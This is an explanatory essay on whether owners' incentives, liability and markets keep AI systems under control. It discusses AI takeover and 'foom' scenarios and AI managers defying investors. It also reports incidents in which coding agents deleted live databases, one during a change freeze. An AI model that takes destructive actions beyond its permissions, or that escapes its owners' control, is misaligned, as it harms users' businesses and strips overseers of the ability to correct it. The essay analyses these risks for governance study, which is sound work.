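# Why organisations have incentives to keep their systems under control, and when those incentives fail

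## Why owners are expected to keep their own systems under control

Most people who own a firm, a machine or a piece of software want it to do what they set it up to do, and they usually lose money when it doesn't. A haulier whose lorry crashes loses the lorry, and a bank whose trading program malfunctions has to pay for the trades. This self-interest keeps a good deal of ordinary technology reasonably safe without outside supervision. People who work on AI governance, the study of how laws, markets and institutions should steer AI, disagree about how far it will do the same for advanced AI. When the company that builds an AI system stands to lose most if the system goes wrong, outsiders can leave most of the testing and supervision to the company, but they have less reason to do so when most of the loss falls on other people or the company cannot foresee it.

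In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 3 August 2017, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for leaving owners to keep their own AI systems under control. He did not find it at all obvious that one group losing control of one AI would endanger the whole world, though it seemed to him that many people then working on AI risk did.

### Terms, and a bakery van

The owner of a system or firm is whoever has a right to its profits and would lose its value if it failed. A loss of control happens when the system or firm acts against the owner's wishes and the owner cannot promptly correct or stop it. A precaution is anything that takes money, time or other resources and lowers the chance or size of a loss, such as testing, monitoring or delay. The owner's own stake is the part of the total loss that falls on the owner without any lawsuit, and external harm is the part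 that falls on everybody else. An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

Suppose a bakery parks its $30,000 delivery van on a hill. If the brakes fail, the van will roll into a neighbour's shop, destroying the van and doing $70,000 of damage to the shop. A yearly brake service costs $800 and reduces the chance of this from 2 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. These figures are made up for illustration. The yearly cost in the table is the expected loss plus the price of the service, if the bakery buys it.

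| Whose loss | Loss if the van rolls | Yearly cost without the service | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery and neighbour together | $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| Bakery, if nobody can sue it | $30,000 | $600 | $950 |
| Bakery, if it must pay for everything and can | $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| Bakery, if it must pay for everything but has only $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 |

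A baker who considers only the van skips the service, although it would leave the bakery and the neighbour $700 a year better off together. The threat of a lawsuit persuades the baker to buy it, but not if the bakery is a company that owns only the van and $20,000 in cash. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested in a company, then caps the loss at $50,000, and the service again costs slightly more than it is worth to the baker.

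Steven Shavell, an economist of law at Harvard Law School, sets out the social aim in *Liability for accidents* (2008) as minimising x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm to victims. If the owner would also lose s in an accident, the sum to minimise becomes x + p(x)(s + h). An owner who never has to pay for harm to others minimises x + p(x)s. Both aims lead to much the same spending on care when h is small relative to s. Otherwise, the owner will spend about as much as the social aim requires only if something, usually a court, makes the owner pay for h.

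### The argument of 2017

Hanson's reasoning in the Overcoming Bias post runs in four steps.

1. People who create an organisation or a complex technical system and then lose control of it can lose the resources they put in. They may also face liability and retaliation from the rest of the world.
2. They therefore have an incentive to manage their organisations and systems reasonably well, and usually do.
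3. If an organisation harms outsiders anyway, the outsiders can respond through law, competition, social norms and politics.
4. So outsiders need not pay much attention to the internal management of other people's organisations, and nothing obvious about AI changes that.

Hanson describes the third step in the most detail. Victims can accuse a rogue organisation, its owners and its managers of breaking the law. Anyone who feels hurt by it can have less to do with it. People it has not hurt may also punish it informally, because their associates reward them for upholding a norm. Political coalitions can exclude it and then turn the policies of governments and other large organisations against it. None of these responses requires outsiders to approve the organisation's actions beforehand or to understand its motives. Hanson contrasts them with the measures that AI researchers were proposing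 at the time: kill switches, prior approval of what an AI does, and motives designed to make it want to help humanity.

Hanson's evidence for the second step is the general record. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter, yet people keep them largely under control in the ways that matter most. None has destroyed the world. Small organisations survive next to large ones without being taken over by force, and outsiders can influence and profit from organisations through elections, boards of directors and voting stock. He grants that these methods sometimes fail, citing wars, revolutions, theft and lies. He claims only that they work "reasonably well", and his post has no figures for how often owners lose control or who bears the losses when they do. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the usual mechanisms will stop working.

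One reader worried that AI might be a commons, where each user gets the whole gain from a risky act and everyone shares the harm. A reply under the post rejects the comparison because whoever deploys an AI and loses control of it "directly loses value". Much of the argument depends on this claim. The deployer clearly does lose something, but it also matters how much they lose compared with everyone else. The bakery table shows that an owner with a real stake in the van may still skip the service.

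The post also makes a claim about timing, which is independent of its claim about whether owners or outsiders should do the work. Hanson thought that AI able to raise these problems might be decades or centuries away, and that people knew too little about its design to prepare for it. He argued similarly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, saying that people will know more later and that resources spent now have other uses. This argument for waiting largely no longer applies, because companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Engineers therefore have real systems to study, and Hanson expects work on control to be useful once they do.

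### Local losses, bystanders and tolerable costs

That autumn, in *An Outside View of AI Control*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that when a social organisation drifts out of control, the main victims are the people who started it and took part in it. He expected the same of AI. Most software would do narrow tasks, where the main dangers are bad work and hostile takeover. Deeper control problems would be concentrated in tasks of very wide scope, such as investment, management, law and governance, and even there the damage would stay local. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors in firms that let AI make the key decisions may lose their investments. Hanson acknowledged that what counts as "local" is growing, since people coordinate on an ever larger scale.

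Investors and customers at least partly chose their exposure, but bystanders did not. Hanson discusses bystanders in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a later Overcoming Bias post. Firms and armies already face the risk of coups, in which the management stops answering to the owners or the government. He thinks the usual methods are enough to deal with coups, and that a coup in one organisation poses little threat to outsiders ("I'm not especially threatened by your losing control of yours"). Cars, planes and nuclear power plants worry him somewhat more, because they can hurt people nearby. He relies on liability for these, backed by enough insurance to cover the losses, and sees no reason to treat them differently when an AI is in control.

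Hanson made his reservation about outsiders more explicit in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He wrote that organisations monitor and test their AIs in detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their AIs cause. When a mistake slips through, the makers and their customers bear most of the harm. But if some failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations that make the AIs, he would "plausibly extend liability law" to cover them, and perhaps require insurance. So in his argument, the law has to supplement the owner's own incentives where harm to outsiders is large.

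The failures discussed so far are ones that somebody notices and stops. Hanson also addresses control that is never quite complete, using the economics of agency problems. These arise when a person or system acts for somebody else, has different aims, and works partly out of that person's sight. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay written in collaboration with Tom Davidson, explains that economists use "agency rents" to measure what such failures cost the person in charge. In "AI Risk, Again", an early 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes the rents that leaders draw from their positions as a rough guide to the size of today's control problems. Owners, suppliers and customers pay these rents, which are higher at non-profits and publicly held companies than at privately held ones. Competition keeps them tolerable. AI managers might be faster and more competent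 than their human owners, and culturally more distant from them. Even if that multiplied the rents by two or four, Hanson thinks humans would still have a rich and growing future, so long as each venture that suffered a coup was only a small part of the world.

A rent is a steady loss, such as an inflated salary or a comfortable job that produces nothing. The concept describes losses from a self-serving manager much better than losses from a reactor accident, and Hanson acknowledges that leaders' rents are not the only control problem. The claim that two or four times today's rents would be bearable is therefore about average costs. An owner could pay modest rents every year and still face a small chance of a very large loss.

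### Losing a system and losing a firm

Hanson's argument covers two situations that differ in who can still act. In his example, a taxi firm uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and can replace it. The firm bears the loss and can turn the AI off, so this hardly amounts to a loss of control on the definition above. It would become one if the scheduler kept running after the firm had tried to turn it off.

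Suppose an AI runs the whole taxi firm and stops responding to the investors. The investors still own the firm, but the AI controls its bank accounts, contracts and staff. The investors have to act from outside, by cutting off money and supplies, and Hanson concedes that the AI "might do substantial damage" before it runs out. Human managers can put shareholders in the same position.

These failures can happen separately. A firm's engineers may lose control of a system that managers and shareholders wanted to keep safe. Or the system may do exactly what the managers ask while the managers serve themselves, for instance by launching early to collect a bonus. Shareholders have then lost control of the firm, though nobody has lost control of the system. Hanson offers a different reassurance for each kind of failure. He says that coups in firms and armies do little harm to outsiders, but relies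 on liability and insurance for machines that can hit bystanders. It therefore matters whether a particular AI failure looks more like a boardroom coup or a runaway vehicle.

### The case Hanson leaves out

Hanson makes one exception to the argument, for an intelligence explosion, or "foom". In the version described in the 2017 Overcoming Bias post, a small team finds a large improvement in the design of its AI, the improved AI helps to find more, and within hours to months the system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law, competition, norms and politics might then fail to control it, and safety would depend more on whether it started from a safe design. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to care about the owner's internal management before anything went wrong. Hanson thinks this scenario is very unlikely, though others disagree. He has also proposed extra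 damages for incidents that come close to it, in the Overcoming Bias post *Foom Liability*.

Not all critics accept that the explosion is the only important exception. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that many people who expect gradual progress, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, still fear AI coups. The commenter wanted Hanson to say which of these people's premises was false, rather than give a separate argument for safety. If the commenter is right, Hanson's argument needs testing even under gradual progress, the case he designed it for.

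### What has to be true for the argument to work

Hanson's steps imply a list of conditions, though he does not set one out, and the economics of liability helps to fill it in. The abstract of Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four things that determine whether lawsuits or regulators control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each method costs to run. Hanson's argument also has to hold inside the firm and in its market, so it needs more conditions than these four.

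1. The system has an identifiable owner. Somebody has to hold the stake, and victims have to know whom to sue or shun. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, five days passed between the platform's disclosure and OpenAI's statement that its own models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

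2. The owner's loss comes close to the total harm. The own stake counts towards this, and so do damages, lost customers and any other punishment. The sum can fall well short, since individuals and firms, as Shavell points out, often cause harm far beyond what they own.

3. The people who make the decisions share that loss. An owner acts through managers and engineers, and a loss to shareholders restrains them only if some of it reaches their pay, their jobs or their reputations. In the simplest model of negligence, injurers always take enough care to escape blame. Among the reasons why courts find negligence all the same, Shavell mentions that firms cannot perfectly control their employees.

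4. Rivals do not make care unaffordable. Precautions take money and time, and a careful firm has to survive long enough to benefit from them. Hanson expects competition to help, because customers can leave a supplier whose AI behaves badly. That requires customers who can tell the difference and who care about the harm in question, including harm to other people.

5. The dangers become visible in time. An owner can weigh a precaution only with some idea of how p(x) falls as x rises, and people who do not know how much care is right may, on Shavell's account, take too little. Hanson relies on gradual change here. In "AI Risk, Again" on Overcoming Bias he expects the transition to an AI economy to last roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for standard testing to catch a system whose aims have gone wrong.

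6. Courts and markets survive the failure. Damages deter an owner only if somebody will be left to award and collect them, and lost business hurts only while there is business to lose. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls harms beyond this limit "practically non-compensable". Human extinction is one, and so is a disaster that stops the legal system from working. But Weil's category begins well short of that. If an AI system killed a million people, the courts might still be open, and the damages would exceed anything that the company or a plausible insurance policy could pay.

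## What owners lose when their own system fails

A self-interested owner chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, to minimise x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of failure at that level of spending and L is everything the owner would lose in a failure. L includes any damages the owner expects to pay, up to the limit of what the owner has.

Engineers usually fix the obvious faults first and need more time and money to find the rest, so the chance of failure, p(x), falls steeply at first and then flattens as spending rises. The owner keeps spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens where −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of failure per extra dollar and L is the loss from a failure. If even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the owner spends nothing on precautions.

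### A worked example

Suppose an AI company is about to release a system that has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly if the company does nothing to prevent it. The company would lose $100 million in a failure. Every $1.39 million spent on testing and monitoring halves the chance of failure, so if the company spends x million dollars, the chance is p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/2). These figures are invented, like those in the bakery example.

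The first dollar the company spends on precaution reduces its expected loss by five dollars. After it has spent x million dollars, the next dollar reduces the expected loss by 5e^(−x/2) dollars, which equals one dollar when x = 2 ln 5, about 3.22. The company therefore spends $3.22 million and accepts a 2 per cent chance of failure.

If the failure would also cost outsiders $900 million, the total loss is $1 billion. The next dollar of spending then reduces the combined expected loss by 50e^(−x/2) dollars, and the best level of spending for everyone together is 2 ln 50, or $7.82 million. That leaves a 0.2 per cent chance of failure. The costs in the table are spending plus expected loss.

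| Spending on precaution | Chance of failure | Cost to the owner | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10.00m | $100.00m |
| $3.22m | 2% | $5.22m | $23.22m |
| $7.82m | 0.2% | $8.02m | $9.82m |

When the company stops spending at $3.22 million, one more dollar would prevent $10 of expected loss, but other people would bear $9 of that loss. Spending $7.82 million instead would leave the company $2.80 million worse off and reduce the outsiders' expected loss from $18 million to $1.8 million.

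The company bears a tenth of the loss and spends about two-fifths of the best amount, but its chance of failure is ten times what it should be. Comparing safety budgets may therefore understate the problem. With a curve of this shape, spending rises only with the logarithm of the owner's stake, while the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the stake. An owner with $20 million or less at stake would spend nothing, because the first dollar would save a dollar at most.

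### The Gordon–Loeb model

The same stopping rule appears in a well-known model of spending on computer security, set out in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In the model, a firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing extra, and spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v). L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss from a successful one, so a firm that spends nothing extra expects to lose vL.

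Gordon and Loeb used two families of curves, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz+1), to model how spending z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to S. The parameters α and β measure how effective the spending is. If L is the potential loss, the firm's expected loss without that spending is vL. In both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e of vL, or about 37 per cent, and often it should spend much less. If β is 1 in the first family, the maximum is 25 per cent.

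For a given v, the second family has the same exponential shape as the worked example. In both, if the first dollar of precaution saves u dollars, the best amount to spend is ln(u)/u of the expected loss with no precaution. For the company with $100 million at stake, u is 5 and this share is 32 per cent. The share peaks at 37 per cent, which is the bound, when u is about 2.72, and falls to 8 per cent when u is 50. The firm spends little when u is barely above one because protection is poor value, and when u is very large because a small budget removes nearly all the risk.

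The bound applies to the firm's own expected loss. If risk falls exponentially as spending on precautions rises, a company that expects to lose $10 million would never spend more than $3.68 million, no matter how effective the precautions were or how many outsiders were at risk.

To get this result, Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, that it cares only about the average outcome, and that the possible loss is not catastrophic. The result also depends on the choice of curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure can approach 100 per cent. This happens when each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before until the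 threat disappears, so that removing the threat completely is worth nearly the whole expected loss. The 37 per cent figure therefore holds only for particular curves. The safer conclusion is that a firm that cares only about the average outcome will not spend more than its own expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may sensibly leave its most vulnerable information unprotected. In one example from their second family, with L at $400,000, the firm spends money on protection only if v is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. An owner could reason the same way about an AI system that is very hard to control.

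### Past spending and future value

An owner whose system fails can lose what it would have earned from then on. Gordon and Loeb suggest measuring this loss as the present value of the profits a firm would miss on current and future sales. Hanson's argument begins with the resources people put into a system and lose when they lose control of it. Strictly speaking, those resources are already spent whether or not the system fails, so they give the owner no reason to take care.

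A company that has spent $500 million training a model might expect to earn only another $15 million from it after a rival releases a better one. On the curve in the worked example, it would spend nothing on precautions. A company that expects to earn $100 million from a model that cost $5 million to train would spend $3.22 million on them.

The loss is smaller still if the owner can replace the system cheaply, because L is then the cost of replacement plus the earnings missed in the meantime. AI models are easy to copy, so if one runs out of control on a customer's computers, its developer normally still has the model and can keep selling it to everyone else. The developer may have to pay for repairs, and it may lose the customer. It may also lose time, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. The cost of developing a model is therefore a poor guide to how much its owner would lose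 in a particular failure.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code for Knight's order router to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and never retested the function.

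When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without limit. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those as well. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

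Most of this loss fell on Knight's shareholders. The share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, based on the falls reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). Within a week, new investors had put in $400 million for stock they could convert into about 73 per cent of the company. Knight told its shareholders that it might not have been able to keep operating without this money (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Its *Form 10-K* for 2012 shows a pre-tax loss of $537 million, after a profit of $187 million the year before. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of the trading loss.

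Knight's orders also affected outsiders. They moved many share prices, so some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight said that none of its customers had been hurt. Much of the money probably went to the people who traded with Knight, since it had bought shares at prices that its own orders had pushed up and then sold them for less. The owners' loss may even have been larger than the net loss to everyone together, and they had at least as much reason as society did to prevent the failure.

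Knight nevertheless went without a cheap precaution, a written procedure for double-checking the installation, which the SEC concluded could have averted the whole event. If a second technician's check had cost $1,000, it would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of a $460 million loss by one in 460,000. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after leftover test data got into live trading. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

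A federal rule already required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, so Knight had a legal duty as well as a very large stake of its own. The formula assumes that an owner knows roughly how p(x) falls with spending, but Knight's managers do not seem to have known that such a failure was possible.

### AI agents that damage their users' businesses

AI agents have caused similar losses on a smaller scale. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a Replit coding agent when it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

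On 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage, lost data and disruption for PocketOS and its customers. Frank Landymore of the news site Futurism reported that the company had to work from a three-month-old copy until Railway managed to restore the data. PocketOS would have lost much more without that help.

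Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a television season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and its collection doesn't measure how often agents fail. The losses in these reports are mostly given as hours and lost work, which makes them hard to compare with what the businesses stood to lose.

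PocketOS bore the first loss, so it had good reason to restrict the agent's access and keep backups somewhere else, but it could not retrain Claude. Anthropic and Cursor could make the agent safer, but they did not own the database. Sometimes the developer is also the victim. Landymore mentions an outage at Amazon Web Services after the company's own AI coding tool deleted a coding environment. More often, a developer gains from preventing accidents like these only if its customers will pay for a safer product.

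### Why controllable models are worth more

Customers should be willing to pay more for a safer model. Suppose a business buys an AI model, has $100 million at stake and faces the curve in the worked example. It spends $3.22 million on precautions and still expects to lose $2 million, so the risk costs it $5.22 million. If it could buy a model with a 2 per cent chance of failure from the start, it would need no further precautions and would bear only the $2 million expected loss. The business would therefore pay up to $3.22 million more for the safer model. It might pay even more if it could also give the model longer tasks with fewer people watching.

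The developer can sell the same improvement to many customers. If it had ten customers like this one and could charge them everything they saved, it would spend $7.82 million on safety, the same as if it had $1 billion of its own at stake. In practice, the customers keep part of the saving. Tsoy (2026) analyses this case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

In Tsoy's four-stage mathematical model, one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies face fines and lose reputation for such mistakes, but the provider does not.

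1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each party anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order. A firm's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's general data helps less with the firm's particular task. The term with b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If each unit of data costs λ, and A is the profit a firm gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit, the firm minimises λk + Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β. This is the precaution formula again,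 with spending on data added to the loss from accidents. Tsoy points out that the accident curve has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

Competition between the firms makes A larger. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking business from the other agencies. The agency gains from those captured sales, but the industry as a whole does not. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's gain from a lower cost is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the gain to the whole industry, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the firms' incentives lead to about 53 per cent more effective safety data than would maximise their joint profits.

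This comparison is between competing firms and firms that act together, and does not mean that every extra competitor makes products safer. Tsoy finds that the level of safety firms would choose for themselves falls as the number of firms grows, because each sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs.

The provider pays for its own safety training and recovers the money only through fees. Suppose its bargaining power gets it half of what each firm gains. It then pays for each extra dollar of training in full but receives only half the benefit. If it charges flat subscriptions, ρ is 0.5 and the firms still do some training of their own, it will use only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more training, but each firm negotiates with it separately.

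When the provider underinvests, firms that also do their own training make up the difference with their own data. Accidents do not become more common, but the industry pays more than it needs to for the same safety. Underinvestment can make products less safe when firms rely on the provider for all of the training. PocketOS was closer to relying on its provider in this way.

Tsoy's results are theoretical and use no data on what companies spend. They also exclude catastrophic risk. Tsoy considers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which increase in proportion to use and become predictably rarer as training data grows. A business can notice these errors, and it loses money when its customers complain. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a rare failure that would cost outsiders $900 million. The model therefore gives some support to Hanson's expectation that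 markets will deal with everyday failures, but it has little bearing on very large ones.

Buyers will also pay for control only if they can check that they are getting it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this checking to become the main constraint on AI's usefulness, because computers keep making the work cheaper while checking it still takes human time. They think companies that can certify and insure what their agents do will have a commercial advantage. But they also expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check to widen, until an individual firm can profit by using unchecked agents and leaving much of the risk to others.

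If precautions in the worked example became five times as expensive, halving the chance of failure would cost $6.93 million. An owner with $100 million at stake would then save only one dollar by spending the first dollar, and so would spend nothing and accept a 10 per cent chance of failure. Spending $23 million would be best for everyone taken together, and would reduce the chance to 1 per cent.

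## Punishment by customers, investors and business partners

Buyers who cannot check a product before they buy it can still stop buying it once it has failed them. If the seller expects to earn money from them for years, the threat of losing them may be enough to make the seller take care, even without the courts. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1980s and have since tested parts of it on airlines, carmakers and polluters.

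### The price premium as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assume that customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but that if a firm sells any customer something worse than it promised, all customers know by the next period and none buys from it again.

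Even a boycott this complete would not deter cheating by itself. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm that sells a cheap version at the full price makes a profit once, so every firm would cheat. Customers would expect this and pay only what the cheap version is worth, and nobody would make the good one. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost, which gives an honest firm a continuing profit. This profit works like a bond, a deposit that the firm forfeits if it breaks its promise.

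Let m be the extra profit that the premium brings in each year, r the yearly interest rate, and g the one-off gain from cutting quality. A premium that lasts for ever is worth m/r. If d is the chance that customers find out and leave, the firm keeps its quality up when

g < d × m/r.

Klein and Leffler's own condition amounts to the case where d is 1, since they assume that customers always find out.

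Suppose a company earns a premium of $20 million a year on an AI coding agent. At a discount rate r of 10 per cent, the premium is worth $200 million. Skipping a round of testing would save $30 million, but the company would lose the whole premium if customers noticed and all of them left. A less-tested agent may work well enough for years, however, and the company gains by skipping the tests if d, the chance that customers notice, is below 15 per cent. If only a fifth of its customers would leave, the company risks losing $40 million, and d must be above 75 per cent to deter it. If it expects a rival to catch up after two years, the premium is worth only about $35 million, and d must be above 86 per cent even if every customer would leave.

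Customers in real markets also forget, fail to warn each other, and are replaced by new customers who haven't heard about past cheating. Klein and Leffler note that this raises the gain from cheating and so the premium needed to prevent it. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation works imperfectly because sellers are rewarded for good quality only after a delay. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) adds that the premium repays sellers for what they spent on building a reputation, as well as deterring cheating.

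Klein and Leffler treat advertising and other spending that a firm cannot recover as a sign that it will probably keep its promises. The spending shows customers that the firm expects to be around long enough to earn the money back. Money already spent gives an owner no reason to take care, so the deterrent is still the prospect of losing future income.

If the theory is right, firms with more profit to lose should be safer. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, describes Rose's own study of 35 US carriers from 1957 to 1986. When a carrier's operating margin was five percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 5 per cent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 per cent lower. The link seemed strongest among small and mid-size carriers. Rose points out that it could have other explanations, since an airline short of cash may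 be unable to pay for maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Reading a penalty from share prices

Most of the evidence on reputation comes from event studies, which compare a company's share returns around the time of a piece of news with the returns expected without it. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, for instance, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) subtract a share's average daily return over 229 trading days, ending 16 days before the news, from its return on the day of the news. If investors forecast well, the difference, called the abnormal return, measures everything they expect the news to cost the owners, including fines, repairs, higher insurance premiums and lost sales.

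Researchers estimate the loss due to lost reputation by subtracting the costs they can count from the total loss. This estimate also includes any costs they failed to count.

A different error arises when investors anticipate a recall, because the fall in the share price then understates the loss. If they already see a 10 per cent chance of a product recall, the price already reflects a tenth of its cost, so it falls by only the other nine-tenths when the recall comes. Jarrell and Peltzman corrected for this in their 1985 study of recalls, one of the best known in this literature, and found that the correction made little difference.

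### Air crashes

Airlines should be a favourable case for the theory. The victims are mostly customers, crashes are widely reported, and insurers pay most of the direct costs, so a fall in the share price should mainly reflect the later losses investors expect.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987 into 34 they blamed on pilot error and 22 where the airline was not at fault. According to Rose, the airlines' shares fell by about 1.6 per cent in one day and 2.3 per cent in two days after the pilot-error crashes, an average loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums accounted for about $10 million of this. After the other crashes, the estimated falls were roughly half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish airlines only for crashes that are their fault. Rose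 is more doubtful, because a test that pools the two groups cannot reject the possibility that investors reacted to both in the same way.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board and found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. They call such losses quite small next to the total social cost of an accident. They also compared passenger traffic after crashes with an estimate of what it would have been without them. Crashes had almost no effect on demand while the government still regulated fares and routes. In 13 accidents after deregulation, the airline lost 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, or about 1 per cent of a year's traffic. This estimate is only marginally statistically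 significant.

Passengers can react strongly but briefly to a crash. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, DC-10 bookings on the 14 routes studied were a third below normal in the first fortnight. Eight weeks after the crash, they were within 10 per cent of their earlier level. The shares of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, moved with the market.

The company had fared much worse ten years earlier, when it lost about 10 per cent of its market value in the four days after a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, and another 10 per cent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the whole fleet. But a study of 18 routes found no systematic change in passengers' choices in the six months after that crash. Rose suspects that investors were reacting more to what the FAA might require than to the manufacturer's reputation.

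Later studies have not settled the matter. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) examined the shares of airlines not involved in a crash and found signs that some passengers switch to direct competitors. In *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, Krieger and Chen (2015) found that a manufacturer's shares fall by nearly half a per cent after a typical accident, and that the reaction differs strikingly depending on who might be to blame. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein accept that airline shares move a good deal after crashes, but they attribute this to short-term trading and do not think it gives airlines a direct reason to be safer.

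A small reaction is also hard to interpret. Passengers who already know that flying carries some risk may learn little from one crash, since even a careful airline will occasionally have one. Punishment would be mild if passengers paid no attention, but as Rose observes, it would also be mild if airlines were so afraid of losing their reputations that they never cut corners. After an American Airlines jet collided with an Army helicopter in January 2025, killing 67 people, surveys reported in Axios' *How American Airlines responded to fatal crash* (2025) showed no change in trust or in willingness to buy. This result fits either explanation, and the surveys did not measure actual bookings.

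### Recalls

The most encouraging early evidence for the theory came from product recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that a recall reduces a company's market value by far more than it costs to carry out, about twelve times as much by one reading of their figures. They concluded that shareholders' losses were large enough to deter companies from making dangerous products.

Bromiley and Marcus disagreed. They identified 147 major car recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983 and analysed the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at during the previous year. On average, share prices recovered most of the loss about a week after the announcement. Lasting losses were largely confined to Chrysler, which was then vulnerable, and to 1977–78, when the road safety regulator was enforcing the rules so vigorously that it had more cars recalled than the industry made. Managers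 at other companies, or in other periods, would have had little to fear from the stock market.

Managers may not notice a fall in share prices that appears only as an average across many recalls. A manager who works on product development sees a handful of recalls, and if the shares rise after some of them, the manager could reasonably conclude that investors don't care. In one study of companies accused of bribery, fraud and illegal political donations, the shares rose in more than 40 per cent of cases.

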